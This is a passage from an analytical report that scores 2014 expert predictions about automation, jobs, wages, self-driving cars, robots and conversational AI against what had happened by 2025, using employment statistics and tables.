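Frey and Osborne revised part of their 2013 argument in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024). They had thought that computers would struggle with conversation, even in writing, and with creative work. They now accepted that language models could do a good deal of both, but still expected work that people do face to face, or with their hands in untidy places, to be hard to automate.

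### Eight occupations from the canvassing

The table compares claims from the canvassing with what happened to employment. Most of the figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections programme. In 2015 the programme published job counts for 2014 and projections for 2024, and it later published counts for 2024. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) has counts for May 2025, but it is less suitable for testing the projections because it leaves out the self-employed and combines surveys going back to November 2022.

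This report grades claims that an occupation would shrink against how much occupations normally change. According to Handel's figures, about half of American jobs in 1999 were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10% per decade. A claim therefore gets one point if the occupation shrank by at least 10%, and two if it shrank by at least 25%. A claim that an occupation would "largely disappear" needs a fall of 50% for one point and 75% for two.

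| Occupation | Claim for 2025 | Jobs in 2014 | Jobs in 2024 | Change | Bureau's projection, 2014–24 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | Fewer jobs (Osswald) | 1.80 million | 2.24 million | +24% | +5% | 0 |
| Taxi drivers | Will "largely disappear" (Epstein) | 234,000, with chauffeurs | No comparable count | Unknown | +13% | 0 |
| Bank tellers | Fewer jobs (Osswald) | About 500,000 | About 330,000 (latest count) | −34% | −8% | 2 |
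| Cashiers | Fewer jobs (Osswald) | 3.4 million | 3.2 million | About −7% | +2% | 0 |
| Customer service staff | Machines do almost all customer service (Donath) | 2.58 million | 2.81 million | +9% | +10% | 0 |
| Paralegals | "Substantial impact" on jobs (Howard) | 280,000 | 376,000 | +35% | +8% | 0 |
| Document-review lawyers | Nearly all these jobs gone (an attorney) | 779,000 lawyers of all kinds | 865,000 | +11% | +6% | Cannot be scored |
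| Radiologists | People see X-rays only when machines disagree (Boyd) | 36,258 | 37,068 (in 2019) | +2% | None | 0 |

Mike Osswald, an executive at the marketing firm Hanson, expected fewer jobs for tellers, cashiers, truck drivers and customer support workers. He got the direction right for tellers and cashiers but wrong for the other two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics got three of the four right, missing only the fall in cashier jobs. The Bureau advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of its projections, not the exact figures, and on that basis it was a better guide than Osswald.

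Osswald would get one point for cashiers if a fall of 5% were enough. Handel mentions self-checkout, mobile payments and shops that give checkout duties to their sales staff as reasons to expect fewer cashiers, and little of that depends on AI.

Boyd made a much stronger claim about drivers, predicting that widespread use of autonomous vehicles would be "the immediate end of taxi drivers and truck drivers". Read literally, the claim is conditional and cannot be scored, because such vehicles were not in widespread use by the deadline. If Boyd meant that the drivers would be gone by 2025, as the rest of the answer suggests, the claim scores zero. Henning Schulzrinne, who did not expect self-driving vehicles to displace truck drivers, gets two points.

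### Why the taxi figures mislead

Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, expected taxi drivers to disappear, as lift operators had, because nobody would need a human to steer. The Bureau's survey of employers found about 180,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2014, and Wagedex now lists 41,050 taxi drivers. Taken at face value, that is a fall of 77%, which would earn his forecast two points.

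However, the two figures describe different groups. In 2014 taxi drivers and chauffeurs shared one occupation code. The government later split it into "taxi drivers" and "shuttle drivers and chauffeurs", and moved some bus drivers into the second group. A grader who compares the old code with the new taxi driver code alone will find a collapse that didn't happen. Adding the two new codes together doesn't fully fix this, because the total includes those bus drivers.

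The employer survey also leaves out the self-employed. This makes a modest difference for truck drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.68 million in its employer survey for May 2015 and 1.80 million in its broader series for 2014. The difference is far larger for taxi drivers, because most Uber and Lyft drivers are independent contractors. Uber had about 160,000 active drivers in the United States at the end of 2014, according to a study by Uber economist Jonathan Hall and Alan Krueger of Princeton, and the company grew much larger over the next decade.

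Traditional taxi firms lost a lot of business, mainly to other human drivers who found passengers through an app, but also because the pandemic kept people at home in 2020. Driverless taxis operated in only a few American cities by the end of 2025, so they can't explain much of the decline. More people were driving passengers for money than in 2014, and Epstein's claim scores zero.

Epstein's broader forecast was much better. He thought the net number of jobs lost would be "fairly small" and that the losses would fall mostly on manual and service workers.

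### Tellers, paralegals and lawyers

The people who predicted job losses were most clearly right about bank tellers. NELP's *$15 Minimum Wage for Bank Workers* (2015), a brief from a group that campaigns for low-paid workers, put the number of tellers at almost half a million. About a third of those jobs have since disappeared, four times the decline the Bureau projected.

The chief executive of a financial software company also foresaw the reason, asking in the canvassing, "who needs a branch teller when you can have that teller in your pocket?" Customers moved to banking apps, and banks closed thousands of branches. An app is a fair example even though it isn't a robot, because the jobs question covered "networked, automated" applications as well as AI.

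Alex Halavais was right that bank tellers would decline but dated the decline too early. Halavais expected other service jobs to "go the way of phone operators and bank tellers", as though cash machines had already eliminated most tellers by 2013. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches.

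Predictions about legal jobs were less accurate. Alex Howard, a writer in Washington, expected automation to have a substantial effect on paralegals, medical secretaries and transcriptionists, and called for "massive retraining efforts". But the number of paralegals grew by more than a third in ten years. His forecast for transcriptionists was better supported, since employment of medical transcriptionists fell by 45% between 1999 and 2018.

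Frey and Osborne had put paralegals at high risk and lawyers at low risk, yet paralegal jobs grew three times as fast as lawyer jobs. This may be because law firms were trying to save money. Handel reports that the Bureau expected paralegals to take over work from legal secretaries and junior lawyers. Software that makes paralegals more productive may also give firms more reason to hire them instead of lawyers.

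The anonymous attorney's first claim was that by 2025 nobody would have a job reviewing documents, except "the most opaque" ones. The Bureau has no separate code for lawyers who do this work, so the claim cannot be scored. A study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, which Handel cites, found that document review took up only about 4% of the hours lawyers billed. Software could therefore have taken over all of it without much effect on the total number of lawyers.

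The second claim was that "many thousands of lawyers" would be out of work. This is almost certain to be true in any year, because even 1% unemployment among 865,000 lawyers is more than 8,000 people.

### Customer service by "scripted agents"

Judith Donath of Harvard's Berkman Center predicted that customer service would be "almost entirely done with scripted agents". A fair rule would give this prediction two points if machines handled at least 90% of customers' enquiries without human help, and one point if they handled at least 75%.

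Nobody publishes a national figure for the share of enquiries that machines handle, but employment gives a rough check. There were 9% more customer service staff in 2024 than in 2014. Suppose people handled nearly all enquiries in 2014 and each worker still handles as many as before. If machines now handled 90%, there would have to be about 11 times as many enquiries as in 2014 (1.09 ÷ 0.1). Even at 75%, there would have to be more than four times as many. Phone menus already answered some enquiries in 2014, so the real multiples would be somewhat lower, but the claim is still very hard to believe.

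Individual companies came closer. In 2024 the Swedish payments firm Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered and began recruiting people again. Klarna was an early and enthusiastic user, but even its best figure was below the level needed for one point.

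Donath's claim therefore scores zero, though it looks more plausible than it did a few years ago. American employment in customer service peaked at around 3 million in 2019 and had fallen by about 7% by 2024. ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022, so language models can explain only the later part of that fall. They are also not "scripted", because they generate their answers as they go. Donath was probably picturing a better version of the phone menu. Mary Joyce, a consultant, probably was too, but made the more cautious prediction that firms would adopt agents "more sophisticated than current voice-recognition systems". That prediction was right and scores two points.

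### X-rays and radiologists

The first of Boyd's two predictions about X-rays was that several AI systems would examine them. By 2025 American regulators had authorised more than 900 AI products for radiology, but that count doesn't measure how many hospitals use each product or on how many patients. No one publishes the share of American X-rays that software examines, so we can't score the prediction.

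The second prediction, that people would look at an X-ray only when the machines disagreed, was wrong. In 2025, American radiologists still routinely read and signed off X-rays, including those that software had already checked. The idea was not absurd, since European regulators had approved a product in 2022 that could report on healthy chest X-rays by itself, but such automated reporting was far from normal practice in the United States.

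Other experts shared Boyd's view. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was very pessimistic about radiologists' job prospects over the next five to ten years. Handel also quotes a prediction from a paper in a leading radiology journal that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology." Yet the American Medical Association counted slightly more radiologists treating patients in 2019 than in 2014, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the field.

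Radiologists' share of all doctors fell slightly, from 4.40% in 2014 to 4.26% in 2019. Handel doesn't know why, but mentions insurers' payment rules, an ageing population and retirements as other influences on the demand for radiologists. The job also involves much besides looking at images, such as deciding which scan a patient needs and discussing the result with other doctors. If software makes scans faster and cheaper to read, doctors may order more of them.

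### Pay and the shrinking middle

Justin Reich, also of the Berkman Center, thought the remaining jobs would be "lower paying and less secure", and summed up the forecast as "The middle is moving to the bottom." The claim about pay was wrong for the typical worker. The median American hourly wage rose from $17.09 in May 2014 to $24.51 in May 2025, or 43%. Prices rose by about 35% over the same period, so the gain after inflation was only roughly 6% over 11 years.

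Mark Johns, a professor of media studies, predicted that "the middle class will continue to shrink". Pew counts a household as middle-income if its income, adjusted for household size, is between two-thirds and twice the national median. By that measure, the middle-income share of the population fell from 61% in 1971 to about 50% in 2015, but was 51% in 2023. Unless the share fell sharply in the next two years, the shrinking had stopped, so Johns's prediction scores zero.

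Other respondents focused on the middle of the job market. For decades, employment had grown in well-paid and badly paid occupations and shrunk in between, a pattern that economists call polarisation. Reich expected it to continue, with "gains of terrible jobs at the bottom". Frey and Osborne predicted instead that it would end, because computers would now mainly replace low-paid work.

Frey and Osborne did better here. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025) that growth in low-paid service jobs had stalled since the mid-2010s, retail sales jobs had fallen sharply and most of the growth was in well-paid occupations. However, online shopping probably eliminated more retail jobs than the robots Frey and Osborne had in mind, and language models have since proved most useful in office work that the two researchers thought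 fairly safe. Their forecast seems to deserve about one point.

Many respondents predicted that inequality would grow. Tom Standage of *The Economist* expected a wider income gap between skilled workers "whose jobs cannot be automated and everyone else". Wage inequality instead fell after the pandemic, when staff shortages forced employers to raise pay fastest in the worst-paid jobs. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that this had reversed roughly a third of the growth in the gap between high and low earners since 1980.

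The gap between high and low wages had stopped narrowing by 2025, when the lowest-paid quarter of workers were getting smaller percentage rises than the highest-paid quarter, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. But this change was too recent to undo the earlier narrowing. The gap was still smaller than in 2014, so the forecast that "inequality will increase" scores zero as a claim about wages.

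The prediction that inequality would grow would score better as a claim about wealth. The richest 1% of American households owned a slightly larger share of the country's wealth at the end of 2025 than in 2014, partly because stock prices had risen so much. An anonymous software engineer who predicted that "power shifts from labor to capital" may well have meant this kind of inequality. Since most respondents didn't specify whether they meant wages, income or wealth, a grader should publish the result for each.

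The respondents usually made claims about causes too. Oscar Gandy thought that the hollowing out of the middle class was "due in no small part" to software, and that this could "only increase". Economists can estimate such effects after the fact. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation caused at least half of the changes in wage gaps between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. No one has made a comparable estimate for 2014 to 2025, when the pandemic, inflation and higher state minimum wages also affected pay. Without one, this part of Gandy's forecast cannot be scored, because wages might have become even more equal if there had been no AI.

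### Hours of work

Hal Varian predicted that the working week would keep getting shorter. He wrote that it had fallen from 70 hours to about 37, and that this had "been going on for the last 300 years". A fall of 33 hours in 300 years is 0.11 hours per year, or about 1.3 hours over the 12 years to 2025. Varian's claim should therefore get two points for a fall of 1.3 hours and one point for half of that.

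The average working week in American private companies fell by 12 minutes, from 34.4 hours in January 2014 to 34.2 hours in December 2025. The figure often changes by at least that much in a couple of months. Varian's 37 hours evidently came from a different source, but the score depends on the change, so his claim scores zero.

Most of the fall in American working hours came before the Second World War, and the 40-hour week has been the usual standard for full-time jobs ever since. Someone who looked only at the previous few decades would have predicted little change and been more accurate than Google's chief economist. They would also have been more accurate than David Brin, the science fiction writer, who told Elon University that the 30-hour week "will finally come true".

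Bob Briscoe predicted that robots would not increase leisure because competition would make well-off people fill any time they saved with more work. He was right about leisure, so the prediction scores two points, though the figures can't show whether competition was the reason.

### Unrest

Several respondents expected automation to cause riots or political upheaval. Vytautas Butrimas, an adviser to a government ministry, wrote that the growing divide between people with more and less education would cause "our first major social unrest" by 2025. An anonymous director of innovation predicted "a lot of social unrest" between 2020 and 2025 because governments and companies were neglecting people who had lost their jobs to technology.

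There was unrest in those years, but neither forecaster should get full marks for it. The protests by millions of Americans after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020 were about policing and racism, and the crowd that stormed the Capitol in January 2021 was trying to overturn an election.

The disputes that were openly about automation were much smaller. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco burned a driverless taxi. That October, dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, and port automation was among their main complaints. The director did not describe strikes by people who still have jobs, and the forecast would score zero under a rule based on what protesters demanded.

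Butrimas's claim is harder to score, because people can be angry about the effects of technology without mentioning it. Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that American districts with more industrial robots had swung further towards Donald Trump in the 2016 election, though few voters would have given robots as their reason. An educational divide could contribute to unrest in the same indirect way. The claim cannot be scored because nobody knows how much unrest there would have been without that divide.

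## Predictions about robots and self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good subject for comparing forecasters, because dozens of respondents to the Pew and Elon canvassing mentioned them and disagreed about almost everything about them. Good records also show how many of these cars existed in 2025. Forecasts about robots in factories, warehouses and homes are harder to grade, partly because people disagree about what counts as a robot.

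### Driverless cars at the end of 2025

A fair test of "self-driving" is that nobody in the car has to watch the road. Only a few taxi services run cars that meet this test. The driver-assistance systems in millions of private cars, including Tesla's, don't meet it because the driver has to be ready to take over.

| Service in the United States | Where the public could ride, December 2025 | Vehicles | Rides |
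|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | About 3,000 | About 15 million in 2025, and over 400,000 a week by the end |
| Zoox, owned by Amazon | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco | About 50 | Free of charge |
| Tesla | Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area | Not published | Paid, but with an employee in the car |

Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that respondents had read about in 2013, reported its own ride figures. Its fleet made up about one in 97,000 of the roughly 290 million cars and light trucks on American roads. The technology executives who expected one car in ten to be driverless overestimated the share by a factor of about 10,000. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, ran a service of similar size and reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025.

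Developments after the deadline don't affect the grades, but Waymo kept growing. It opened in Miami in January 2026, and by the end of February it was also carrying some members of the public in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. In January, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without an employee on board.

### One set of facts, different grades

Vint Cerf's forecast that self-driving cars seemed "very likely by 2025" can be read in at least three ways. An anonymous business school professor predicted that such cars would not come into use. The table grades both forecasts under each reading.

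| Reading | What happened by the deadline | Cerf | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars exist and carry the public | Waymo had done this since 2020 | 2 | 0 |
| People can buy one | Mercedes-Benz sold a system that let drivers look away, but only in slow motorway traffic in two states | 1 | 1 |
| Most people use them | About 5% of American adults had ever ridden in one | 0 | 2 |

Whether Cerf's prediction counts as correct depends on which reading the scorer chooses. The first requires only that self-driving cars exist, so a single working taxi service is enough to make it true. The third requires them to be common, so the number of cars or passengers matters. Cerf probably meant something between the two, because he predicted in the same answer that transport would "likely change a lot".

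Doc Searls's longer forecast is easier to grade. Searls thought 2025 was probably too early for "lots of self-driving cars", except perhaps in "a few isolated geographies". At the deadline, self-driving cars made up far less than 1% of all cars and were numerous in at most five metropolitan areas, so the forecast earns two points. It is also consistent with the first reading of Cerf's forecast. By February 2026, Waymo was in ten metropolitan areas, the most that "a few" could reasonably cover, so Searls's forecast might not have stayed right for long.

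Several other respondents were clear enough to grade.

| Respondent | Claim for 2025 | Kind of claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph Tomlinson, internet pioneer | Self-driving cars arrive "well before 2025" | Existence | 2 |
| Per Ola Kristensson, University of St Andrews | Self-driving taxis exist, but are not fully prevalent until about 2035 | Both | 2 so far |
| Jason Hong, Carnegie Mellon University | Early commercial use in "niche situations", not part of everyday life | Both | 2 |
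| Rebecca Lieb, industry analyst | "Hardly" widespread | Prevalence | 2 |
| Brad Templeton, Electronic Frontier Foundation | "Common in many cities" | Prevalence | 0 |
| Nigel Cameron, technology policy centre | Google's cars are "the default" | Prevalence | 0 |
| William Schrader, PSINet | Society will not allow "free roving" self-driving vehicles | Permission | 0 |

These answers all come from Elon University's page of signed responses. Kristensson's and Hong's are the most impressive because each got both halves right. A forecast of no change would have been right that self-driving cars would be rare but wrong that nobody could hail one.

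A generous grader might give Templeton a point, since five large metropolitan areas contain many cities. But even in San Francisco, where self-driving cars had become familiar, most people still drove themselves or rode with a human driver.

Schrader's claim was about what the public and the law would tolerate. Arizona and Texas had allowed driverless cars on public roads statewide for years. Waymo's cars stay within areas the company has mapped, so one could argue that they don't roam freely, but Waymo chose where to run its service. Schrader's broader expectation of slow adoption was correct, but it was a different claim.

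An unnamed technology policy expert quoted by Pew Research Center predicted that self-driving cars would appear within five years, or by about the end of 2018. Waymo began charging passengers that December but kept employees at the wheel, and it didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until October 2020. The prediction was a near miss and earns one point. The expert also thought it would take more than 13 years for such cars to become more than a niche. Thirteen years from the canvassing is around the end of 2026, so that part can't be given a final grade yet, though it was holding up at the deadline.

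### The cars that were supposed to go away

Stowe Boyd wrote that autonomous cars would "radically decrease car ownership" and that "perhaps 70% of cars in urban areas would go away". The reasoning was that a private car is parked most of the time, so a shared one could replace several. Waymo's figures give this some support. Its 3,000 cars provided 400,000 rides a week, or about 19 rides per car per day, far more than a family car provides.

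But the number of cars and light trucks on American roads rose from about 250 million in 2014 to about 290 million in 2025. Boyd's claim has the same problem as the one about truck drivers, because it depends on autonomous cars being widely used, and they weren't. Taken literally, it cannot be scored, and as a forecast for 2025 it gets zero. It is still unclear whether car ownership would fall in a city where most taxis were driverless and cheap. Driverless cars could also add traffic, as a professor in Tokyo suggested to Pew Research Center, because people who can sleep or watch a film in the car may be willing to travel further.

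### Were the sceptics right for the right reasons?

The sceptics correctly predicted that few cars would drive themselves, but they gave at least five reasons, and some held up better than others.

Searls expected it to take a long time to fit self-driving cars into a century of local, state and national rules. Liam Pomfret, a doctoral student in Australia, thought governments would be too slow. Rules did hold companies back in some cases. New York had no driverless taxis open to the public in 2025, and federal safety standards made it difficult for Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel. But regulation was probably not the main obstacle, because driverless taxis also spread slowly in states with permissive laws. At the end of 2025, Waymo was open to the public in only one metropolitan area in Arizona and one in Texas.

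**Liability.** Marc Rotenberg, the privacy campaigner, correctly predicted that self-driving cars would not be widely used within ten years. His reason was that there was "too much liability". Liability didn't stop self-driving taxi services, because one company owns the cars, insures them and can pay when something goes wrong, but it probably slowed sales to private buyers. A manufacturer that tells the owner to keep watching the road leaves most, but not always all, of the responsibility with the owner. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the driver had been using its Autopilot system.

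**Cheap labour.** A driverless taxi competes with people who drive their own cars for Uber and Lyft. Obi, a company that compares ride prices, found in the spring of 2025 that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, against $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Some riders liked having no driver enough to pay more, but a service that costs 31% more than Uber is unlikely to replace most car journeys. The sceptics had a good point, at least for the early years.

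Technical difficulty seems to be the most important reason self-driving cars spread slowly. It also made the other reasons worse, since slow technical progress keeps costs high and gives regulators grounds for caution. In Pew Research Center's full report, Fred Baker, an engineer at Cisco, pointed out that an automated system can handle the events it was designed for, but not others, "such as a child chasing a ball into a street". Waymo's cars can now handle that event, but other unusual situations remained a problem. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the road. Google had started the project in 2009, and it took 11 years to reach a public driverless service in a sunny city with wide streets.

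**Old cars and new roads.** Jonathan Grudin and Kristensson both mentioned the existing fleet. Grudin was right that cars last a long time, and by 2025 their average age had risen to 12.8 years, according to the research firm S&P Global Mobility. But the number of self-driving cars stayed low because nobody was selling them, not because old cars were still on the road. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year, so if all of them had been self-driving for just one year, they would have made up more than 5% of the fleet. Carol Wolinsky, a marketing consultant, thought adoption would be slow because the necessary roads would take many years to build, but Waymo's cars use ordinary roads.

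Schrader's reason was that fear of job losses would slow adoption. California offers some evidence for this. Its legislature passed bills in 2023 and again in 2024 requiring a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters union strongly supported both bills, but the governor vetoed them. Job fears had political influence, but they hadn't kept driverless taxis out of California's two largest urban areas.

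The best forecast about the public's reaction came from an employee of the Network Information Center, who told Pew that there would be "several highly visible screw-ups", followed by a backlash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. The forecast earns two points. It was more useful than a guess about the number of cars because a company could have prepared for such an accident.

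### Factories

In February 2015 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, predicted that robots would do about 25% of manufacturing tasks worldwide by 2025, up from about 10%. The Associated Press soon reported a different version, in which robots had taken 10% of the jobs "that can be automated" and would have more than 23% by 2025. If only half of factory work can be automated, 23% of that half is less than 12% of the total. Neither version means that a quarter of factory workers would lose their jobs, since a robot can take over one task and leave the worker with the rest.

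Nobody counts the tasks that robots do, but the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counts the industrial robots.

| Industrial robots worldwide | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In use | About 1.5 million | 4.7 million |
| Installed during the year | About 220,000 | 542,000 |
| Installed in China | 57,000 | 295,000 |
| Installed in the United States | 26,000 | 34,000 |

The number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers rose from 66 in 2014 to 162 in 2023. If robots did 10% of the tasks in 2014, as BCG assumed, and each robot still does as much work relative to a person, their share of tasks would have reached about 21% by 2023. It could easily have been close to 25% by the deadline.

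The right grade for this forecast is "cannot be scored," because estimates of the starting percentage differ too much. For 66 robots to do 10% of the work alongside 10,000 people, each robot must do as much as 17 workers. Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot in Germany eliminated about two manufacturing jobs. If a robot does the work of only two people, robots did about 1% of the tasks in 2014 and 3% in 2023. The true figure may lie in between, since a robot can also do work that no person did before.

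BCG's prediction that investment in robots would grow by about 10% a year, up from 2% or 3%, is easier to check. The number of robots installed grew by about 9% a year between 2014 and 2024, although nearly all the growth came before 2022. Spending must have grown more slowly than the number installed, because robots became cheaper. A score of one point for this prediction seems fair.

Henning Schulzrinne expected more robots in countries such as China as wages rose, but thought American firms had less reason to buy them because people earning close to the minimum wage did many of the suitable jobs. That was an excellent forecast. Installations rose fivefold in China and by less than a third in the United States. Rising wages were probably only part of the cause in China, where the government also subsidised robots heavily. Tomlinson did much worse on factories than on cars. He thought robots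 might eliminate blue-collar jobs "completely by 2025", but American manufacturers still employed more than 12 million people. His answer included the word "possibly", so it was not strictly wrong.

### Warehouses

The Microsoft researcher danah boyd suspected that "the biggest impact will be in warehouses". Amazon, the largest warehouse operator in the United States, publishes a few figures that help test this.

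| Amazon worldwide | End of 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 15,000 | 1 million (July) |
| Employees, including office staff | 154,000 | About 1.58 million (December) |
| Robots per 100 employees | 10 | 63 |

Most of these robots are low, wheeled machines that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker. They are much simpler than a welding arm, so comparing the numbers exaggerates the importance of warehouses. Still, American factories added about 160,000 industrial robots between 2014 and 2023, and if only a third of Amazon's robots are in the United States, Amazon alone added about twice as many. The forecast by danah boyd earns two points as a claim about adoption in the United States.

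Asked about job displacement, danah boyd expected most of the disruption to affect blue-collar workers. But American employment in warehousing more than doubled over the period because people bought so much more online. Robots may have kept it from growing faster. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported on internal Amazon documents describing a plan to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture. The claim about robots' effect on jobs cannot be scored without an estimate of how many people Amazon would have hired if it had no robots.

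Schulzrinne also expected robots to do best in "restricted environments such as warehouses, logistics and airports", because a warehouse operator can lay out the floor to suit the machines and keep people out of their way, while a street or a kitchen is much less predictable. His explanation also fits what happened to cars, since Waymo began in a city with good weather and mapped each area in detail before offering rides there.

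### Homes

Nilofer Merchant, a business consultant, predicted that chores would "effectively disappear in terms of time consumption" and that machines could and would take over the basics of life, including driving and buying groceries. Merchant's sentence about machines gave no date, but Pew Research Center (2014) put "By 2025" before it, outside the quotation marks, in a page of ready-made tweets. The addition is defensible because the question was about 2025, but it makes the forecast sound more precise than it was. Merchant also mentioned a ten-year-old son who saw no need to learn to drive or shop, and who would have been about 22 in 2025.

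Judged by Pew's date, the claim about chores was wrong. According to the American Time Use Survey, people spent about 1.8 hours a day on housework, cooking, gardening and similar activities in 2014, and about 2 hours in 2024. Merchant's son was partly right about shopping, because many people now order groceries by phone. But other people are usually paid to collect the order in the shop and drive it to the customer's door.

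Michael Slavitch, an engineer at Diablo Technologies, expected this kind of outcome. He wrote that "partial solutions will dominate", such as parking aids and automatic mowers, and that people "underestimate the value and convenience of cheap labour". In an anonymous response published by Elon University, the president of a technology consulting company similarly expected parking assistance to spread long before self-driving cars, and saw robot vacuum cleaners as a step towards robots that clean a whole house.

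Both were right. Backup cameras have been required on new American vehicles since 2018, and many models can steer themselves into a parking space. The robotics federation counted about 20 million robots sold to consumers worldwide in 2024, up from fewer than 5 million in 2014, most of them for cleaning floors. So Cerf was also right that household robots would become more common. No company was selling a robot that could clean a whole house unaided. In October 2025 the firm 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid robot, but it planned to deliver the first ones in 2026 and to have employees control them remotely for difficult chores.

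Laundry shows why other housework is so much harder to automate than floor cleaning. Unlike a floor, which is flat and stays still, a shirt can crumple into countless shapes, and a machine has to work out which part is the sleeve before it can sort or fold it. François-Dominique Armingaud, a retired IBM engineer, thought a device for sorting laundry would be "not very expensive to produce once the software is written". A Japanese company, Seven Dreamers, spent years developing a machine to fold and sort clothes, and went bankrupt in 2019 without putting it on general sale.

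Slavitch's point about cheap labour also proved true in shops, where Judith Donath had expected robots to stock shelves and bag groceries. In 2020 Walmart ended a project in which robots checked the shelves of hundreds of stores, reportedly because its employees could get similar results in simpler ways. In November 2025 the supermarket chain Kroger said it would close three highly automated warehouses for online orders and rely more on its stores and on delivery firms that use human drivers. The machines may have worked in both cases, but they also had to be better value than the people who were already there.

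### Deliveries

Fred Hapgood predicted that by 2025 "robot helicopters will be ubiquitous" and that Amazon would be "working on same-hour delivery". The first claim may partly reflect the news at the time. On 1 December 2013, six days after the canvassing form opened, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, showed a delivery drone on American television and suggested the service might be ready in four or five years. Several respondents mentioned the idea.

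Delivery drones came into use but were far from ubiquitous. Zipline, one of the largest operators, had made about 2 million deliveries in total by January 2026, many of them carrying medical supplies in Africa. That total is about 0.01% of the more than 20 billion parcels Americans receive each year. Hapgood's claim about helicopters scores zero, unless "ubiquitous" includes the small drones that people fly for fun or photography. The claim about Amazon scores two points, but it was an easy prediction because Amazon launched one-hour delivery in part of New York in December 2014.

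Pavement robots have made more deliveries than drones but are also rare. Starship Technologies, which has run them since the 2010s, passed 9 million deliveries in 2025. DoorDash, a delivery app that relies mostly on people, handles more than 2 billion orders a year. Stowe Boyd's pizza forecast would have been right only if machines made more than half of American pizza deliveries, so it scores zero. Erik Sofge's doubts in *Popular Science* about cost and untidy streets look justified.

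### Humanoid robots

At the end of 2025, humanoid robots were working in only a few factories and warehouses, mostly in trials. The start-up Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over 11 months. That would be evidence that such robots could do useful factory work, but not that factories commonly used them.

A respondent who predicted humanoid helpers in ordinary homes by 2025 was wrong, even if such robots become common by 2030.

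## Predictions about conversation with machines, companionship and care

By the end of 2025, millions of people were having conversations with software every day. Several respondents to the Pew and Elon canvassing had predicted this, though most of them imagined an improved version of Siri. Others were sure that empathy and creative work would stay human, and a few made predictions about machines as lovers, companions or carers.

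### Search, assistants and reading tests

Vint Cerf predicted "conversational interactions with computer-based systems". This earns two points because half of American adults used large language models in January 2025, according to a survey by Elon University (2025). Cerf also thought Google search was "likely to become a dialog". Two-thirds of the language model users in the survey treated the models like search engines, so about a third of adults were already searching by conversation. Google added a conversational mode in 2025, but a search box and a page of results were still the normal way to use Google, so this part of the forecast gets one point.

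Hal Varian expected something closer to *Star Trek*, writing that "day-to-day interaction with devices and data will be by voice". People could talk to their phones in 2025, but they mostly typed and tapped, even when using chatbots that could speak, so that claim scores zero. Varian also thought we would expect the computers we meet "to know us and our history of interaction with them". ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations from April 2025, but customers still had to explain everything again when using the typical bank or airline system, so one point seems fair.

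The head of a company that builds intelligent machines went further than Varian, predicting that by 2025 creative professionals would have a digital assistant that "all but replaces" administrative help by answering the phone, booking appointments, shopping and managing money. Software agents could attempt some of these tasks in 2025, but few people trusted one with all of them, so this forecast scores zero.

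One anonymous software engineer expected AI to pass adult reading comprehension tests by 2020. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly beat the human score on SQuAD, but researchers had designed that test for machines, and the answer to each question was always a phrase from a given Wikipedia passage. Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed in 2017 that adding one misleading sentence to each passage cut the average score of 16 programs from 75% to 36%, which suggests that the programs were often just matching words.

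AI took a little longer to do well on tests written for adults. In 2021, computer scientists consulted by the OECD thought AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions in the OECD's survey of adult skills. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 1% on the verbal section of the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. The engineer was about right on the capability but a year or two early, which earns one point. The engineer also predicted in the same answer that AI would take people by surprise by 2025, which earns two points.

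### Whether people can tell

Judith Donath predicted that it would be "frequently difficult to tell (online at least)" whether you were chatting with a person or a program. Researchers have tested this with versions of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which.

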